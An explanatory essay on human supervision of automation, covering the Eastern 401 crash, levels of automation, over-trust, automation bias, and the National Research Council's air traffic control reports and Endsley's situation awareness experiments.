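# Why people over-trust automated decision systems, and what happens to operators who have been out of the loop

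## The basic ideas of supervising an automated system

Automated systems take over routine work, but people usually still supervise them. A pilot monitors the autopilot, and a doctor signs the prescription that a program suggests. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, have worried for half a century about how well people do this remaining work. Supervisors may miss the machine's errors, follow its bad advice, or react late and badly when it fails. The crash of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 is an early case that illustrates most of the ideas the field has used since.

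### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, a Lockheed L-1011 with 176 people aboard was approaching Miami from New York. When the pilots lowered the landing gear, the green light that should have confirmed the nose wheel was locked did not come on. The captain broke off the landing, and the aircraft climbed to 2,000 feet and headed out over the Everglades. He told the first officer, who was flying, to switch on the autopilot.

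The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the next six minutes from the flight recorders. According to its *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973), the first officer took out the light assembly and jammed it when he tried to put it back. The captain divided his attention between helping him and giving orders to the others. He sent the second officer below the flight deck to check the nose wheel through an optical sight, and an airline maintenance specialist riding in the cockpit later went down to help.

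At about 11:37 p.m. the autopilot stopped holding the aircraft at its altitude. A push of 15 or 20 pounds on the control wheel would release the altitude hold, and the Board thought the captain might have leaned on the wheel as he turned to speak to the second officer. The rest of the autopilot stayed on, in a mode that keeps the aircraft steady but responds to light pressure on the wheel. The aircraft lost 100 feet, and half a minute passed before anyone recognised the loss. About two minutes later engine power began to fall, probably because one or both pilots had eased back the throttles to reduce speed, and the aircraft started to sink again. At 11:40:38 a half-second chime signalled that it was 250 feet off its selected altitude, but nobody remarked on it. The alert system also had a flashing amber light, but Eastern's version suppressed it below 2,500 feet, according to *Lockheed Model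 L-1011*, an account by the US aviation regulator, the FAA.

A minute later a controller in Miami saw a reading of 900 feet on his radar display. He knew the display sometimes showed false altitudes, and he asked only how things were coming along. The crew asked to turn back towards the airport. At 11:42:05 the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." Seven seconds later the aircraft hit the swamp. Ninety-nine people died in the crash, and two survivors died later of their injuries. The nose wheel had been down and locked all along; both bulbs in its indicator light had burned out.

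Only the autopilot's altitude hold had disengaged, though later writers often say that the autopilot itself did. *Flight to the Future* (1997), a National Research Council study of air traffic control, uses this slightly loose wording and gives the crash as an early example of excessive trust in automation. The difference matters because the autopilot went on steering the heading that the crew had selected, and its lever would have stayed where the pilots had put it. A small light on the panel and the letters "ALT" would have gone out, but little else would have changed except the instrument readings that nobody was watching.

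The accident can also be read as a failure to divide work among the crew, a lesson airlines drew from it. The Board blamed the crew's preoccupation with the gear light and faulted the captain for failing to ensure that one pilot watched the flight at all times. But the Board also warned that crews rely more on automatic equipment as it becomes more reliable, and it heard testimony that pilots depended on the autopilot more than its designers had expected. The two readings are compatible, because a captain who believes that the autopilot is holding the altitude has less reason to assign somebody to watch the flight.

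### From doing the task to supervising it

The National Research Council, through which the US national academies advise the government, defines automation as a device or system that does, fully or partly, a job that a person used to do. What counts as automation therefore changes over time. An electric starter motor counted when drivers still remembered the hand crank, but is now seen as an ordinary part of the car. The Council still counts cruise control and autopilots. The operator is the person who runs or supervises the automated system, such as a pilot, a driver, a clinician or the user of an AI agent. A decision aid is automation that only recommends a judgement or an action, which the operator accepts or rejects.

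When a machine takes over a task, the operator's job becomes what engineers call supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) describes this as starting, monitoring and adjusting a process that otherwise runs automatically. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divides the supervisor's work into six functions: planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience (Sheridan, in *Automation*). On Flight 401, the plan was to circle at 2,000 feet while the crew dealt with the landing gear, and the crew programmed the autopilot to do this. They then failed to monitor it, so they had almost no time to diagnose the problem or intervene. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) describes just two tasks left to the operator, watching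 the machine and either calling for help or taking over when it goes wrong.

Supervisory control rests on the idea of a control loop, a cycle of measuring, comparing and correcting. A driver who wants to keep to 100 kilometres an hour looks at the speedometer, notices that the car has slowed on a hill, presses the accelerator and looks again. Cruise control does the same by measuring the speed, comparing it with the set speed and adjusting the throttle until the two match. The driver is then outside this inner loop. She still chooses the set speed and can switch the system off, but she no longer makes the small corrections, so she loses the steady information she got from making them. The National Research Council compares the supervisor to a boss who may not know in detail what the staff are doing, and who knows less with each added layer of management.

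An operator is out of the loop when he no longer takes part in the decisions or control actions of a process that he is still expected to supervise. The difficulty comes from having to supervise, which someone using a washing machine, for example, does not have to do. Excluding the operator is sometimes justified. The nuclear industry came to require that any safety action needed within ten minutes of a major event be automatic, with the operator watching but not intervening, because people under stress were too slow and unreliable.

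### How much the machine decides

There are many arrangements between doing everything by hand and handing everything over to the automated system. The usual description is a ten-level scale that Sheridan published in 1987 and the National Research Council printed in its 1997 report. In slightly plainer words, the levels are as follows.

| Level of automation | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything |
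| 2 | Sets out all the options for action |
| 3 | Cuts the options down to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out the recommended option if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
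| 10 | Decides and acts alone, without regard to the person |

A satnav that offers three routes and waits for the driver to choose is at level 3. A computer that will restart in ten minutes to install an update, unless its owner postpones the restart, is at level 6. A washing machine is at level 7 or above. The Council supposes that most people are happy with that level for a washing machine, but would want a baby-sitting robot at level 1 or 2, if they wanted one at all.

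Real systems do not always fit a single level of the scale. The altitude hold on Flight 401 acted without a pilot's approval and displayed its status on a panel, much as at level 7, but a pilot could override it with a push, which the National Research Council's account of level 7 does not allow. When the Council reprinted the scale in *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), it cautioned that the levels are relative and qualitative, and that they describe the choice of an action better than the gathering of information. Researchers who want to cover both use a combined measure called the degree of automation, which rises as the machine takes over more of a task and as it takes over later stages of the task. The stages run from gathering information to acting.

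### Awareness, trust and checking

Situation awareness is knowing what is going on around one. The engineer Mica Endsley's more precise definition, which she restates in Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995), has three parts: perceiving the relevant elements of the surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. A person can have one part and lack another. The first time Flight 401 lost height, the crew eventually perceived the loss but apparently did not comprehend that the altitude hold had disengaged. During the final descent, they did not perceive the loss of height until the last seconds.

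The third part failed in a later accident, when a Boeing 757 crashed approaching Cali, Colombia. The crew entered the letter R into the flight computer for a nearby beacon called Rozo. The computer's database used R for a different beacon, near Bogotá, so the aircraft turned off course. The pilots noticed after more than a minute, spent several minutes working out what had happened, and turned back. Endsley observes in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft* that they knew their altitude throughout but gave no sign of knowing how close the ground was as they kept descending.

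Operators over-trust a system when they believe it is more reliable than it is. They can do this without being lazy. The NTSB concluded that Flight 401's crew did not know how little force on the wheel would change the aircraft's attitude in the autopilot's basic mode. They had had little chance to learn this, because Eastern's procedures prohibited flying in that mode. The remedy for over-trust is calibrated trust, which matches the system's actual reliability in the current situation. An L-1011 pilot with calibrated trust would have relied on the altitude hold in cruise and checked the altimeter after anyone had leaned across the controls. Calibrated trust also rules out the opposite mistake of ignoring or switching off a system that deserves to be used.

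Complacency means checking an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants. The word is easy to misuse after an accident. A single missed failure does not prove complacency, because nobody can watch every instrument continuously, and an operator who checks at sensible intervals will still sometimes miss a failure. The charge is easier to sustain for Flight 401. The crew went four minutes without a proper look at the altimeter, at night and at 2,000 feet, although the airline's own rule was that one pilot must always monitor the flight. They were not careless about everything, since they worked hard to verify a landing-gear light that had given a false warning.

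Automation bias is using a machine's output as a shortcut instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. It can cause omission errors, in which the operator misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a cruise ship ran aground off Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, after a sensor problem in its satellite-based navigation system. The system slowly took the ship off course with no clear sign of failure, and the crew did not check other sources of position information, which the National Research Council notes would have shown the drift. Automation bias can also cause commission errors, in which the operator follows wrong advice without checking other evidence or despite evidence that contradicts it, as when a driver follows the satnav past a no-entry sign into a one-way street.

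### Four explanations

Researchers have four main explanations for why supervisors of automation miss failures or handle them badly. The first is lost awareness, because people who only watch a process know less about its state than people who control it. The second is reduced checking, because operators have little reason to keep checking a machine that rarely fails. The third is deference to advice, which applies mostly to decision aids, whose users may accept a recommendation instead of using their own judgement. The fourth is skill decay, the loss of an ability through lack of practice. The National Research Council gives the example of an engineer who has to give up an electronic calculator and go back to a slide rule.

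Each of these can lengthen what the Council calls recovery response time, the time a person needs to notice an unexpected failure and respond to it properly. Whether a long recovery matters depends on how much time the situation allows. If an autopilot disconnects at 35,000 feet, the crew has minutes to work out what happened and respond, but Flight 401's crew had seven seconds between the first officer's remark and the impact.

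The four problems can also make one another worse. In the Council's account, over-trust leads to complacency, complacency to poor monitoring, and poor monitoring to worse situation awareness. As operators lose practice, their ability can also fall further behind the machine's, which makes them rely on it even more. Accidents therefore rarely fit neatly under one heading. Flight 401 clearly involved both reduced checking and lost awareness, and the captain learned too late that he needed to level the aircraft. Deference to advice played little part, because the autopilot gave none, and nothing in the record suggests that the captain, who had 29,700 flying hours, had forgotten how to level an aircraft.

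## What the National Research Council found about air traffic controllers and automation

The Miami controller who noticed Flight 401's low altitude in 1972 read it from a computer-generated display, but he decided for himself how to keep aircraft apart. By 1994 the FAA was planning tools that would help controllers with those decisions and might one day make them. Members of the aviation subcommittee of the US House of Representatives feared that such tools would reduce controllers' role so much that they couldn't monitor traffic properly or take over when something broke. They suggested that the FAA ask for an independent study, and that autumn the National Research Council set up a Panel on Human Factors in Air Traffic Control Automation.

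### The panel and its question

The National Research Council panel wrote two reports. *Flight to the Future* (1997) covers the air traffic control system of the time, and *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) covers the automation that was coming. The second report lists 16 panel members. Christopher Wickens, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, chaired the panel. Its members included Thomas Sheridan, whose ten-level scale the panel adopted; Raja Parasuraman, who had run experiments on how people monitor machines; and Earl Wiener, who had studied automation in cockpits. An official from the NTSB and a retired member of the FAA's air traffic service also served on it.

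The panel reviewed existing research, heard presentations and visited FAA facilities, but ran no experiments. The second report covers work available by August 1997. Panel members had written some of the research they reviewed, so the reports reflect the views of the field's leading figures more than an outside assessment.

Both reports rest on the premise that a human controller must be able to step in when software fails and, if necessary, run the traffic by hand. The National Research Council defended this premise by showing how badly engineers predict failures. One outage of a newly installed voice-switching system for controllers lasted as long as the total downtime its specification allowed over hundreds of years. In 1998 the panel also mentioned a construction worker with a backhoe who cut the power to New York's approach control centre, an event that hardly any analyst would have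 thought to include in a calculation. The panel concluded that designers must assume that a system will fail somewhere, at some time, and plan for the people who will have to cope.

### The pressure to automate

Forecasters expected many more flights. Hiring more controllers would not help much in the busiest regions, because it would mean dividing the airspace into smaller blocks. Aircraft would then cross more boundaries, and controllers have to coordinate with one another and with the pilot at each one. The National Research Council thought the FAA had already divided the airspace about as far as it could. The only other way to fit more aircraft into crowded airspace was to fly them closer together. Better data and prediction might make that safe, and automation was the obvious way to supply both.

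The panel judged that the automation controllers already had was, on the whole, a success. For example, when an aircraft moved from one controller's sector to the next, a computer now handled the transfer that the two controllers had once arranged by voice. Controllers distrusted this at first but came to like it because it saved them work. They also valued the alerts that warned of two aircraft coming too close, and complained when equipment failures took the alerts away. In 1975, airlines widely installed a device that warned pilots when they were approaching the ground. Over the next five years, crashes of intact aircraft into terrain fell sharply in the countries that required it.

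Most of the controllers' automation, however, gathered and displayed information, and the new tools would go further. The Center-TRACON Automation System, which was in field trials when the panel wrote its second report, would advise controllers on how to resolve conflicts, which are predicted breaches of the minimum distance between two aircraft. Hardly any controllers had worked with such automation, so the panel had to base its argument largely on evidence from other workplaces.

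In 1997 the National Research Council warned that most of the evidence on automation came from cockpits, with less from manufacturing and process control. The differences between pilots' and controllers' work could matter, because a pilot operates one aircraft directly, while a controller directs many by giving instructions that others carry out. The panel expected the general principles to apply to controllers too, but it recommended research to find out whether they did.

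### How controllers lose the picture

For a controller, situation awareness means keeping a mental picture of the traffic. The National Research Council described four ways in which high levels of automation can damage this picture. First, the machine may change something without any signal, or with one as slight as a single altered character on a cluttered screen. Second, the controller may miss a clear signal because they have stopped looking carefully. Third, a controller who notices the change may not remember it later, because people remember events better when they cause them. Fourth, the controller may not understand how the machine works, particularly if it solves problems by more complicated methods than a person would use.

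The point about memory matters most to the panel's argument because a better screen would not obviously solve the problem. By 1998 the panel considered the evidence "fairly compelling" that people are less aware of changes made by another agent, human or machine, than of changes they make themselves. Some of this evidence came from basic research on memory, such as Slamecka and Graf's 1978 finding that people remember words better when they produce them from a cue than when they only read them. The panel also cited simulations, including one by Endsley and Kiris (1995), and analyses of aircraft accidents.

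The panel therefore concluded that displays showing what the automation is doing may be necessary for people to respond quickly and well to a failure, but are not sufficient. People also seem to need to make active choices about the system to remember its state.

Suppose two aircraft are converging. One controller works out that a left turn will take the northbound aircraft safely behind the other, and gives the instruction. Another controller sees the same turn recommended on a screen and approves it. Both had the same information, and the aircraft fly the same paths. The panel's argument implies that if the radar fails five minutes later, the controller who worked out the turn is more likely to remember it.

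The panel had some evidence from a 1980 study by Whitfield and colleagues of an early decision aid that proposed solutions to conflicts. As the National Research Council summarises the study, controllers tended to use the proposed solutions when they were busy and short of time, and they lost their mental picture of the traffic. The panel feared that the FAA's planned advisories would have the same effect once controllers routinely accepted them. Controllers turn to the aid when they have the most aircraft to track, which makes the problem worse. This timing also makes the study harder to interpret, because a heavy workload can damage the mental picture even without a decision aid.

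The other study, by Isaac in 1997, concerned flight progress strips. These are slips of paper, one for each flight, on which controllers write the instructions they give. They sort the strips on a board and tilt one sideways as a reminder of unfinished work. Many specialists believe that handling the strips helps controllers remember the traffic. Isaac studied how controllers responded to a radar failure when automation had been updating the strips for them. According to the National Research Council, Isaac found a causal link between the automation and a loss of situation awareness.

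A simpler reason paper strips can help in an emergency is that they keep working. FlightGlobal quoted Ron Longley, a manager at Britain's air traffic service, who liked that a strip cannot crash when the display does. When the power failed at the London control centre, controllers still had a record of every aircraft they were responsible for. That advantage has nothing to do with memory, so anyone testing how automation affects awareness during a failure has to separate the two.

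Manning (1995), however, summarised four studies by the FAA's Civil Aeromedical Institute and the University of Oklahoma on controllers moving from paper to electronic strips. The results generally supported the idea that the change would reduce workload. In its first report, the National Research Council said this research did not support the view that electronic strips impair a controller's memory or picture of the traffic, and it asked for more studies to settle the matter.

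A year later, the panel cited Isaac's finding without hesitation in its opening chapter. Three chapters later, it acknowledged that there was little data to confirm that flight strips help controllers as they are supposed to. It did not reconcile Isaac's result with Manning's. The general claim about memory was therefore well supported in 1998, but the claim that automation makes controllers lose their mental picture of the traffic rested on a few studies whose results were not all consistent.

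### The failure-recovery model

In its 1998 report, the National Research Council panel combined its worries about controllers with the pressure to fly aircraft closer together. It presented the result as a cause-and-effect diagram leading to a graph of the time controllers have to deal with a failure and the time they need.

The time controllers have to respond to a failure depends mainly on the traffic. A radar failure at three in the morning, when the sky is empty, is much less serious than one during rush hour. Automation will probably raise the capacity of the airspace, and the FAA may use the extra capacity to pack aircraft more densely. It could instead make room for more flights by using software to spread out those that bunch up at certain times and places. If aircraft do fly closer together, controllers will have less time to separate them after a failure and fewer safe ways to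 do it, or in the extreme case none.

The panel assumed that the recovery response time, which is the time controllers need to respond properly, is longer when they are less aware of the situation and less practised. It expected automation to contribute to both problems. Denser traffic gives controllers more to monitor, which can lower their awareness. Automation can also send each aircraft along a route that suits it instead of the standard airways, which makes traffic more complex and more variable from day to day. Controllers also lose practice at the tasks that automation takes over.

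The panel recognised that automation can also help controllers. Software that combines scattered data into a forecast of flight paths can make traffic easier to understand, and a controller with less routine work has more attention to spare. The recovery response time also varies with the controller's skill, help from colleagues, the difficulty of the problem and whether anybody expected it.

In the panel's view, the important consequences for safety depend on how far the time available exceeds the recovery response time. In an invented example, controllers under an old system have 120 seconds to separate two aircraft after a failure and need 40, which leaves a margin of 80 seconds. Under a new system, the aircraft fly closer together, so the controllers have only 80 seconds. After months of supervising software, they also need 70 seconds to respond, so the margin falls to 10. Closer spacing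 alone would have left 40 seconds, and slower responses alone 50, so an official who examined the two changes separately might have approved both.

The example also shows why the panel cared which response time planners used in their models. If 70 seconds is the median, half of all responses take longer. A controller who needed 90 seconds would be 10 seconds too late, even though the margin calculated from the median is positive. The panel wanted policymakers to know that using a median or a worst case can lead to very different conclusions, and it asked modellers to justify their choice.

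In the graph, as automation increases, the time available falls and the recovery response time rises. The panel had not measured these relationships. It described the response-time curve as "plausible, but hypothetical" and said researchers still needed models of how people's responses change when automation removes them from the control loop. It thought Endsley and Kiris had collected the kind of data that could begin to test the link.

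The model is most useful as a list of things to measure. Its argument depends largely on the closer spacing between aircraft, which is a choice about how to use automation and not a result of the software. In the invented example, the margin would still have been a comfortable 50 seconds if the FAA had introduced the new system without changing the spacing.

The margin matters only when something fails, so the risk also depends on how often failures occur. A very reliable system with a thin margin may cause fewer accidents than an unreliable one with a generous margin. The panel's diagram includes models that predict failure rates, but the panel had already warned that such predictions deserve little trust, especially for software and human error.

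The kind of failure also matters. An abrupt failure, such as a power cut, gives controllers no time to prepare, but at least they notice it. They may not notice a gradual one, such as a radar slowly losing resolution. Intermittent faults are hard to diagnose because it is difficult to confirm what is wrong. Two unrelated faults at the same time are extremely rare, which the panel pointed out makes them harder to diagnose because controllers don't expect them. A recovery response time measured in a clear, sudden failure could therefore be far too short for some other kinds.

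### Did the panel think that controllers would lose their skills?

The panel's two reports give different answers on skill. In 1997 the National Research Council noted that both pilots and controllers had reported a temporary loss of manual skill after using automation extensively, and that some pilots switched automation off to stay in practice. It also told a story from United Airlines. Training staff noticed that first officers from the highly automated DC-10 were failing more often than expected when they converted to captain on the less automated Boeing 727. The airline advised later candidates to get more practice at flying by hand, and the failures became less common. (The panel dates this to the late 1960s, but the DC-10 entered service only in 1971.)

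The story is suggestive, but the first officers were changing aircraft and learning to command at the same time, which could also explain their failures. The panel did not treat the story as proof, and concluded that there was "no objective evidence", from the laboratory or the field, that prolonged use of automation reduces the manual performance of pilots or controllers.

A year later the panel had little doubt that automating most functions eventually degrades the manual skills involved. It based this view on the nearly universal finding that people forget what they do not practise. It added that nobody knew how large the decline would be for air traffic controllers.

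These statements can be reconciled because they concern different kinds of evidence. The 1997 statement is about direct evidence from studies that follow people who use automation and test how well they do without it. The 1998 statement is an inference from general research on forgetting. The panel supported it with works from 1989 and 1992, so no new experiment had changed its mind. The panel had become more willing to assume that controllers forget skills as other people do. That assumption is reasonable, but it leaves open how fast controllers lose a skill and how much the loss matters.

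Some losses of skill do not matter. Controllers had probably become worse at collecting flight data by hand since computers took over the job, and the National Research Council saw no danger in this. Overall performance can even improve while one skill declines. If software shows controllers where aircraft will be, they may get worse at predicting this in their heads, but the better information may make them better at resolving conflicts.

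The panel worried more about tools that would also propose how to resolve a conflict. Controllers who found the advice good would come to rely on it, and their own ability to resolve conflicts might fade, though they would need it when the tool failed. Manning and Broach (1992) asked controllers who had reviewed plans for future automation which abilities the work would require. The controllers expected numerical reasoning to matter less, because the equipment would do the calculations. But they agreed that they would still need some verbal and spatial reasoning, particularly when they had to take control back from the machine.

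Resolving a conflict between aircraft depends more on judgement than on movement or memory for a procedure, and most research on skill decay did not deal with this kind of ability. The panel called for urgent research on what happens to such high-level cognitive skills when a machine takes over the task.

### What the panel recommended

In its main recommendation on levels of automation, the National Research Council panel favoured high levels for gathering, combining and presenting information. It favoured high levels for choosing what to do only where a task involves little uncertainty and risk. Where these are greater, the panel said automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred option (level 4 on Sheridan's scale).

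A computer can hand responsibility for an aircraft to the next controller on its own, because the panel considered the consequences easy to predict and the risk fairly low. Software may also recommend an instruction to send to an aircraft, but a person should make that decision, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow the instruction wrongly.

The panel did not rule out higher levels of automation for risky tasks, but it set demanding conditions. Designers would have to prevent the loss of vigilance, situation awareness, skill and teamwork. They would also have to counteract complacency, provide a way to recover from failure and ensure that a person or system could resolve the conflict if aircraft came too close. The report is inconsistent about where these conditions begin. In the full recommendations, they apply to automation "above this level", meaning anything beyond a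 suggestion, but in the summary they apply "at or above this level", which includes decision aids that only suggest.

The summary's wording fits the evidence better. Whitfield and colleagues studied an aid that proposed solutions, and controllers who used it still lost their mental picture of the traffic. Under the full recommendations as worded, a similar aid could enter service without any of the safeguards. This mattered in practice because the panel also urged the FAA to work in the near future on decision aids for resolving conflicts.

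The National Research Council advised that when software narrows a controller's choice to a few options, and especially when it recommends one, the controller should carry out the action by hand or by voice, because this would encourage a review of the recommendation. Similarly, it advised that instructions sent to aircraft as digital messages should not load automatically into the flight computer, and that the pilot should have to actively accept them.

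The idea follows from the panel's argument about memory, but it may not go far enough. A controller who reads out a recommended turn has acted on it without working it out. The panel cited no study showing that reading an instruction aloud preserves the picture the way choosing it seems to.

A separate group of recommendations concerned free flight, a proposal to let pilots choose their own routes and, in its stronger versions, keep themselves clear of other aircraft. Free flight would move decisions to pilots rather than to a computer, but controllers would still be left watching traffic they weren't directing, much as they would be under automation. The National Research Council recommended that authority stay on the ground and urged extreme caution about giving pilots more responsibility for separation. It accepted more direct routes as long as they came from a fixed list. Controllers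 rely partly on the lasting features of their sector to understand the traffic, and they would lose those features if traffic patterns changed with every flight.

The National Research Council panel asked designers to ensure that recovery from failure does not depend on skills that are likely to degrade. The backup can require a different skill, or less skill. Where controllers must take over by hand, the panel wanted them to maintain the skill through regular training and to practise any new procedures an emergency would require. It also suggested that designers consider letting controllers adjust how much they delegate. The panel admitted that training for emergencies is difficult, because the possible failures are endless and most will never happen.

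Finally, the panel wanted measurements to replace its hypothetical curve. It asked researchers to time how people respond to improbable events and to find out how much the response depends on skill. It also asked them to work out how simulator results apply to real operations. Controllers in an experiment on emergencies know that one may be coming, but they have little reason to expect one on an ordinary shift.

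## Loss of situation awareness in people who only watch

The National Research Council panel pointed to an experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris as the kind of evidence that could test its hypothetical curve of response times. The experiment supports a view Endsley has argued for about three decades, that operators fail after a handover mainly because they no longer know what is going on.

In Endsley's view, when an automated system fails, an operator who has only been watching has to reconstruct the situation before he can choose what to do. He is in much the same position as someone who takes over a chess game at move 30. The new player can see every piece and may be as good as the person she replaces. But while the clock runs, she has to work out what the first player already knew, such as what the opponent is threatening and why the rook is where it is.

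Loss of situation awareness can explain failures that fading skills and a failure to check the displays can't. A pilot who flew by hand yesterday, or an operator who has been reading the displays all along, may still be slow to understand a sudden failure. Lost awareness can also explain why people do worse after a single laboratory session with an automated system, which is too short for a long-held skill to fade.

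Accidents also fit this view. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) cites a study by Gawron that found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding and working with the automation. This count shows that the problem is real, but not how it compares with the number of accidents that automation prevented. Researchers had to measure awareness to find out whether watching in itself lowers it.

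### How researchers measure awareness

Endsley's three levels of situation awareness are perception, comprehension and projection, and researchers can test each with different questions. They might ask an air traffic controller what altitude a particular aircraft is at (level 1), whether any aircraft is deviating from its instructions (level 2), and which two aircraft will come too close if nobody acts (level 3).

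Endsley's method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The researcher stops a simulation without warning, blanks the displays and asks the participant about the situation as it was a moment earlier. The researcher then scores the replies against the simulator's data.

In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) gave 30 university students a task in which they had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen, with different amounts of help from a computer. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation failed three times, and the student had to work by hand for a minute each time. The other two were frozen at random moments while the student answered questions on all three levels of situation awareness. Because the failures and freezes came in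 separate trials, the study can show that a type of automation both lowers awareness and slows recovery, but not that a student recovered slowly from a particular failure because of what he didn't know at that moment.

*Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026) describes an experiment that used the same technique. People worked alongside a robot, some of them wearing an augmented-reality headset. At three set points, the headset display went white, the robot stopped and the participants stood still to answer questions about the robot and their surroundings. A researcher drove the robot by hand on a fixed schedule, so it was in the same place for everyone during the questions.

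A cheaper method is to ask people how aware they were. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) gives the formula for the most popular questionnaire of this kind, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique. Participants rate ten items, which the researcher groups into understanding of the situation (U), demands on attention (D) and supply of attention (S). The score is

SA = U − (D − S).

The formula is awkward for research on automation because a machine can raise an operator's total without improving their understanding. For example, a hypothetical operator who scores 12 for understanding, 15 for demand and 16 for supply has a total of 13. If a machine takes over most of the work and demand falls to 8, the total rises to 20.

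Self-ratings also correlate very weakly with tests of what people know, according to Endsley's meta-analysis of 37 studies. Endsley invented the SAGAT freeze test, so she is not a neutral judge. A weak correlation doesn't by itself show which measure is better, but the freeze test at least checks people's answers against the facts.

SAGAT's main weakness is that it tests memory. An operator may fail to recall an altitude because she knows where to read it, and in a real failure the display would usually still be there. The psychologist Francis Durso and his colleagues developed an alternative that leaves the display on and times how long the operator takes to answer, so someone who knows where to look scores nearly as well as someone who remembers. A low SAGAT score is therefore most worrying on questions about what the facts mean, because the operator can't read those answers off a screen.

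### The Endsley and Kiris experiment

Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task, choosing routes for a car. An expert system, which is a program that applies rules of the kind a human specialist would use, could help with the choice. The researchers compared five levels of control:

- The person chose the route without help.
- The expert system recommended a route, and the person decided.
- The expert system chose, but needed the person's consent to go ahead.
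- The expert system chose and went ahead unless the person vetoed the choice.
- The expert system did everything, and the person could only watch.

The expert system then failed, and the participants had to choose routes on their own. The researchers measured how long the participants took to decide and questioned them about the situation.

Participants who had worked with automation were less aware of the situation than those who had worked by hand. After the automation failed, those who had only watched took longer to make decisions. Partial automation, which kept people involved in the decision, caused fewer problems than full automation. Low awareness and slow decisions went together, as Endsley's view predicts.

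Participants with automation did worse on comprehension but not on perception. They knew the basic facts about as well as the others did, but understood less of what those facts implied for the choice of route.

Endsley and Kiris considered three possible causes of the loss of situation awareness. The first was poor vigilance, since people may stop paying attention when they have little to do, or trust the machine too much to keep checking it. The second was passive processing, because someone who watches decisions does less mental work on the information than someone who makes them. The third was a change in feedback, since automation often hides or removes information that a person doing the job by hand would receive.

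They favoured passive processing as the explanation, largely by elimination. If the participants had stopped paying attention, they should have missed basic facts, but they hadn't. Changed feedback was an unlikely cause because the people who watched had the same information as the people who chose, although only those who chose had to use it.

The argument is sensible but not conclusive, because inattention can harm comprehension as well as perception. A 2017 review, *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, describes experiments in which people whose minds wandered while reading understood less of the text. A participant whose mind wandered during the navigation task might likewise have noticed the facts on the screen without thinking about what they meant. Endsley and Kiris's results are better evidence that participants kept looking at the screen than that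 they kept their minds on the task.

The people who watched may also have decided slowly partly because they were out of practice at choosing routes. Those who worked without the expert system had just been practising the task that everyone faced after the failure. The correlation between awareness and decision time can't separate the effect of lost awareness from the effect of less practice. To separate them, an experimenter would have to give everyone equal practice beforehand, or brief some of the watchers on the situation just before the failure and see whether they caught up.

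The task also involved much less time pressure than a real emergency. A driver can take time to choose a route, but an aircraft keeps moving while its crew works out what has happened. The experiment therefore supports the claim that watching weakens understanding, but it provides little evidence of how many seconds a controller or pilot would lose.

### Why making a choice helps people remember

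Memory research cited by the National Research Council panel gives some support to passive processing as the explanation. In *The Generation Effect* (1978), the psychologists Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf gave people pairs of words linked by a rule, such as opposites or rhymes. Some participants read both words, for example "long" and "short". Others saw "long" and the letter "s", and had to produce "short". In five experiments, people were better at recognising and recalling words they had produced than words they had only read.

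Both groups ended up with the same words, so the benefit came from the small effort of producing them. The panel based its conclusion that operators need to make active choices partly on this effect.

The comparison with automation is looser than it first looks, because Slamecka and Graf tested memory for single words. That is closest to level 1 awareness, where Endsley and Kiris found no loss. The two results are consistent if the active participants generated the connections between facts rather than the facts themselves. Someone choosing a route has to work out that the shorter road is slower because of its traffic, while someone watching can see the road's length and its traffic without connecting them. This is plausible, but the word experiments don't show it. They make passive processing a credible explanation for the navigation results, but they aren't a second demonstration of it.

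### When the machine gives little sign of what it is doing

Changed feedback probably didn't cause the loss of awareness in the navigation experiment, but it can in other settings. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes laboratory studies by Wickens and Kessel in which people removed from control of a system reacted more slowly and less accurately than people controlling it. One likely reason is that the people in control could feel a change through the control stick, while those who watched had only the display.

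Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. In February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when one of its right-hand engines lost power. The crew noticed the engine trouble, but the autopilot kept correcting for the uneven thrust, which concealed how close the aircraft was to rolling over. When the captain switched the autopilot off, the aircraft rolled and fell more than 30,000 feet before he regained control. A pilot flying by hand would have had to hold the controls further and further over to keep the wings level, and would almost certainly have noticed the danger. Kaber and Endsley cite the incident as an example of lost awareness, though they date it to 1989 and say the autopilot failed.

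Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied how airline pilots work with cockpit computers, described such automation as strong and silent. They meant that it can carry out long sequences of actions without further instructions but gives the crew little sign of what it is doing or is about to do. This often leads to an automation surprise, in which the aircraft does something the crew didn't expect. Earl Wiener had heard pilots repeatedly ask what their automation was doing, why it was doing that, and what it would do next.

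A common source of surprise is the mode error, in which the pilot acts as if the system were in one mode when it is in another. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), Sarter and Woods argued that this had become a harder problem as automation grew more capable. A simple device changes mode only when the user changes it, but the system on a modern flight deck may also change mode when the aircraft reaches a certain altitude or when a protection against excessive speed activates. The pilot then has to track changes that nobody in the cockpit made.

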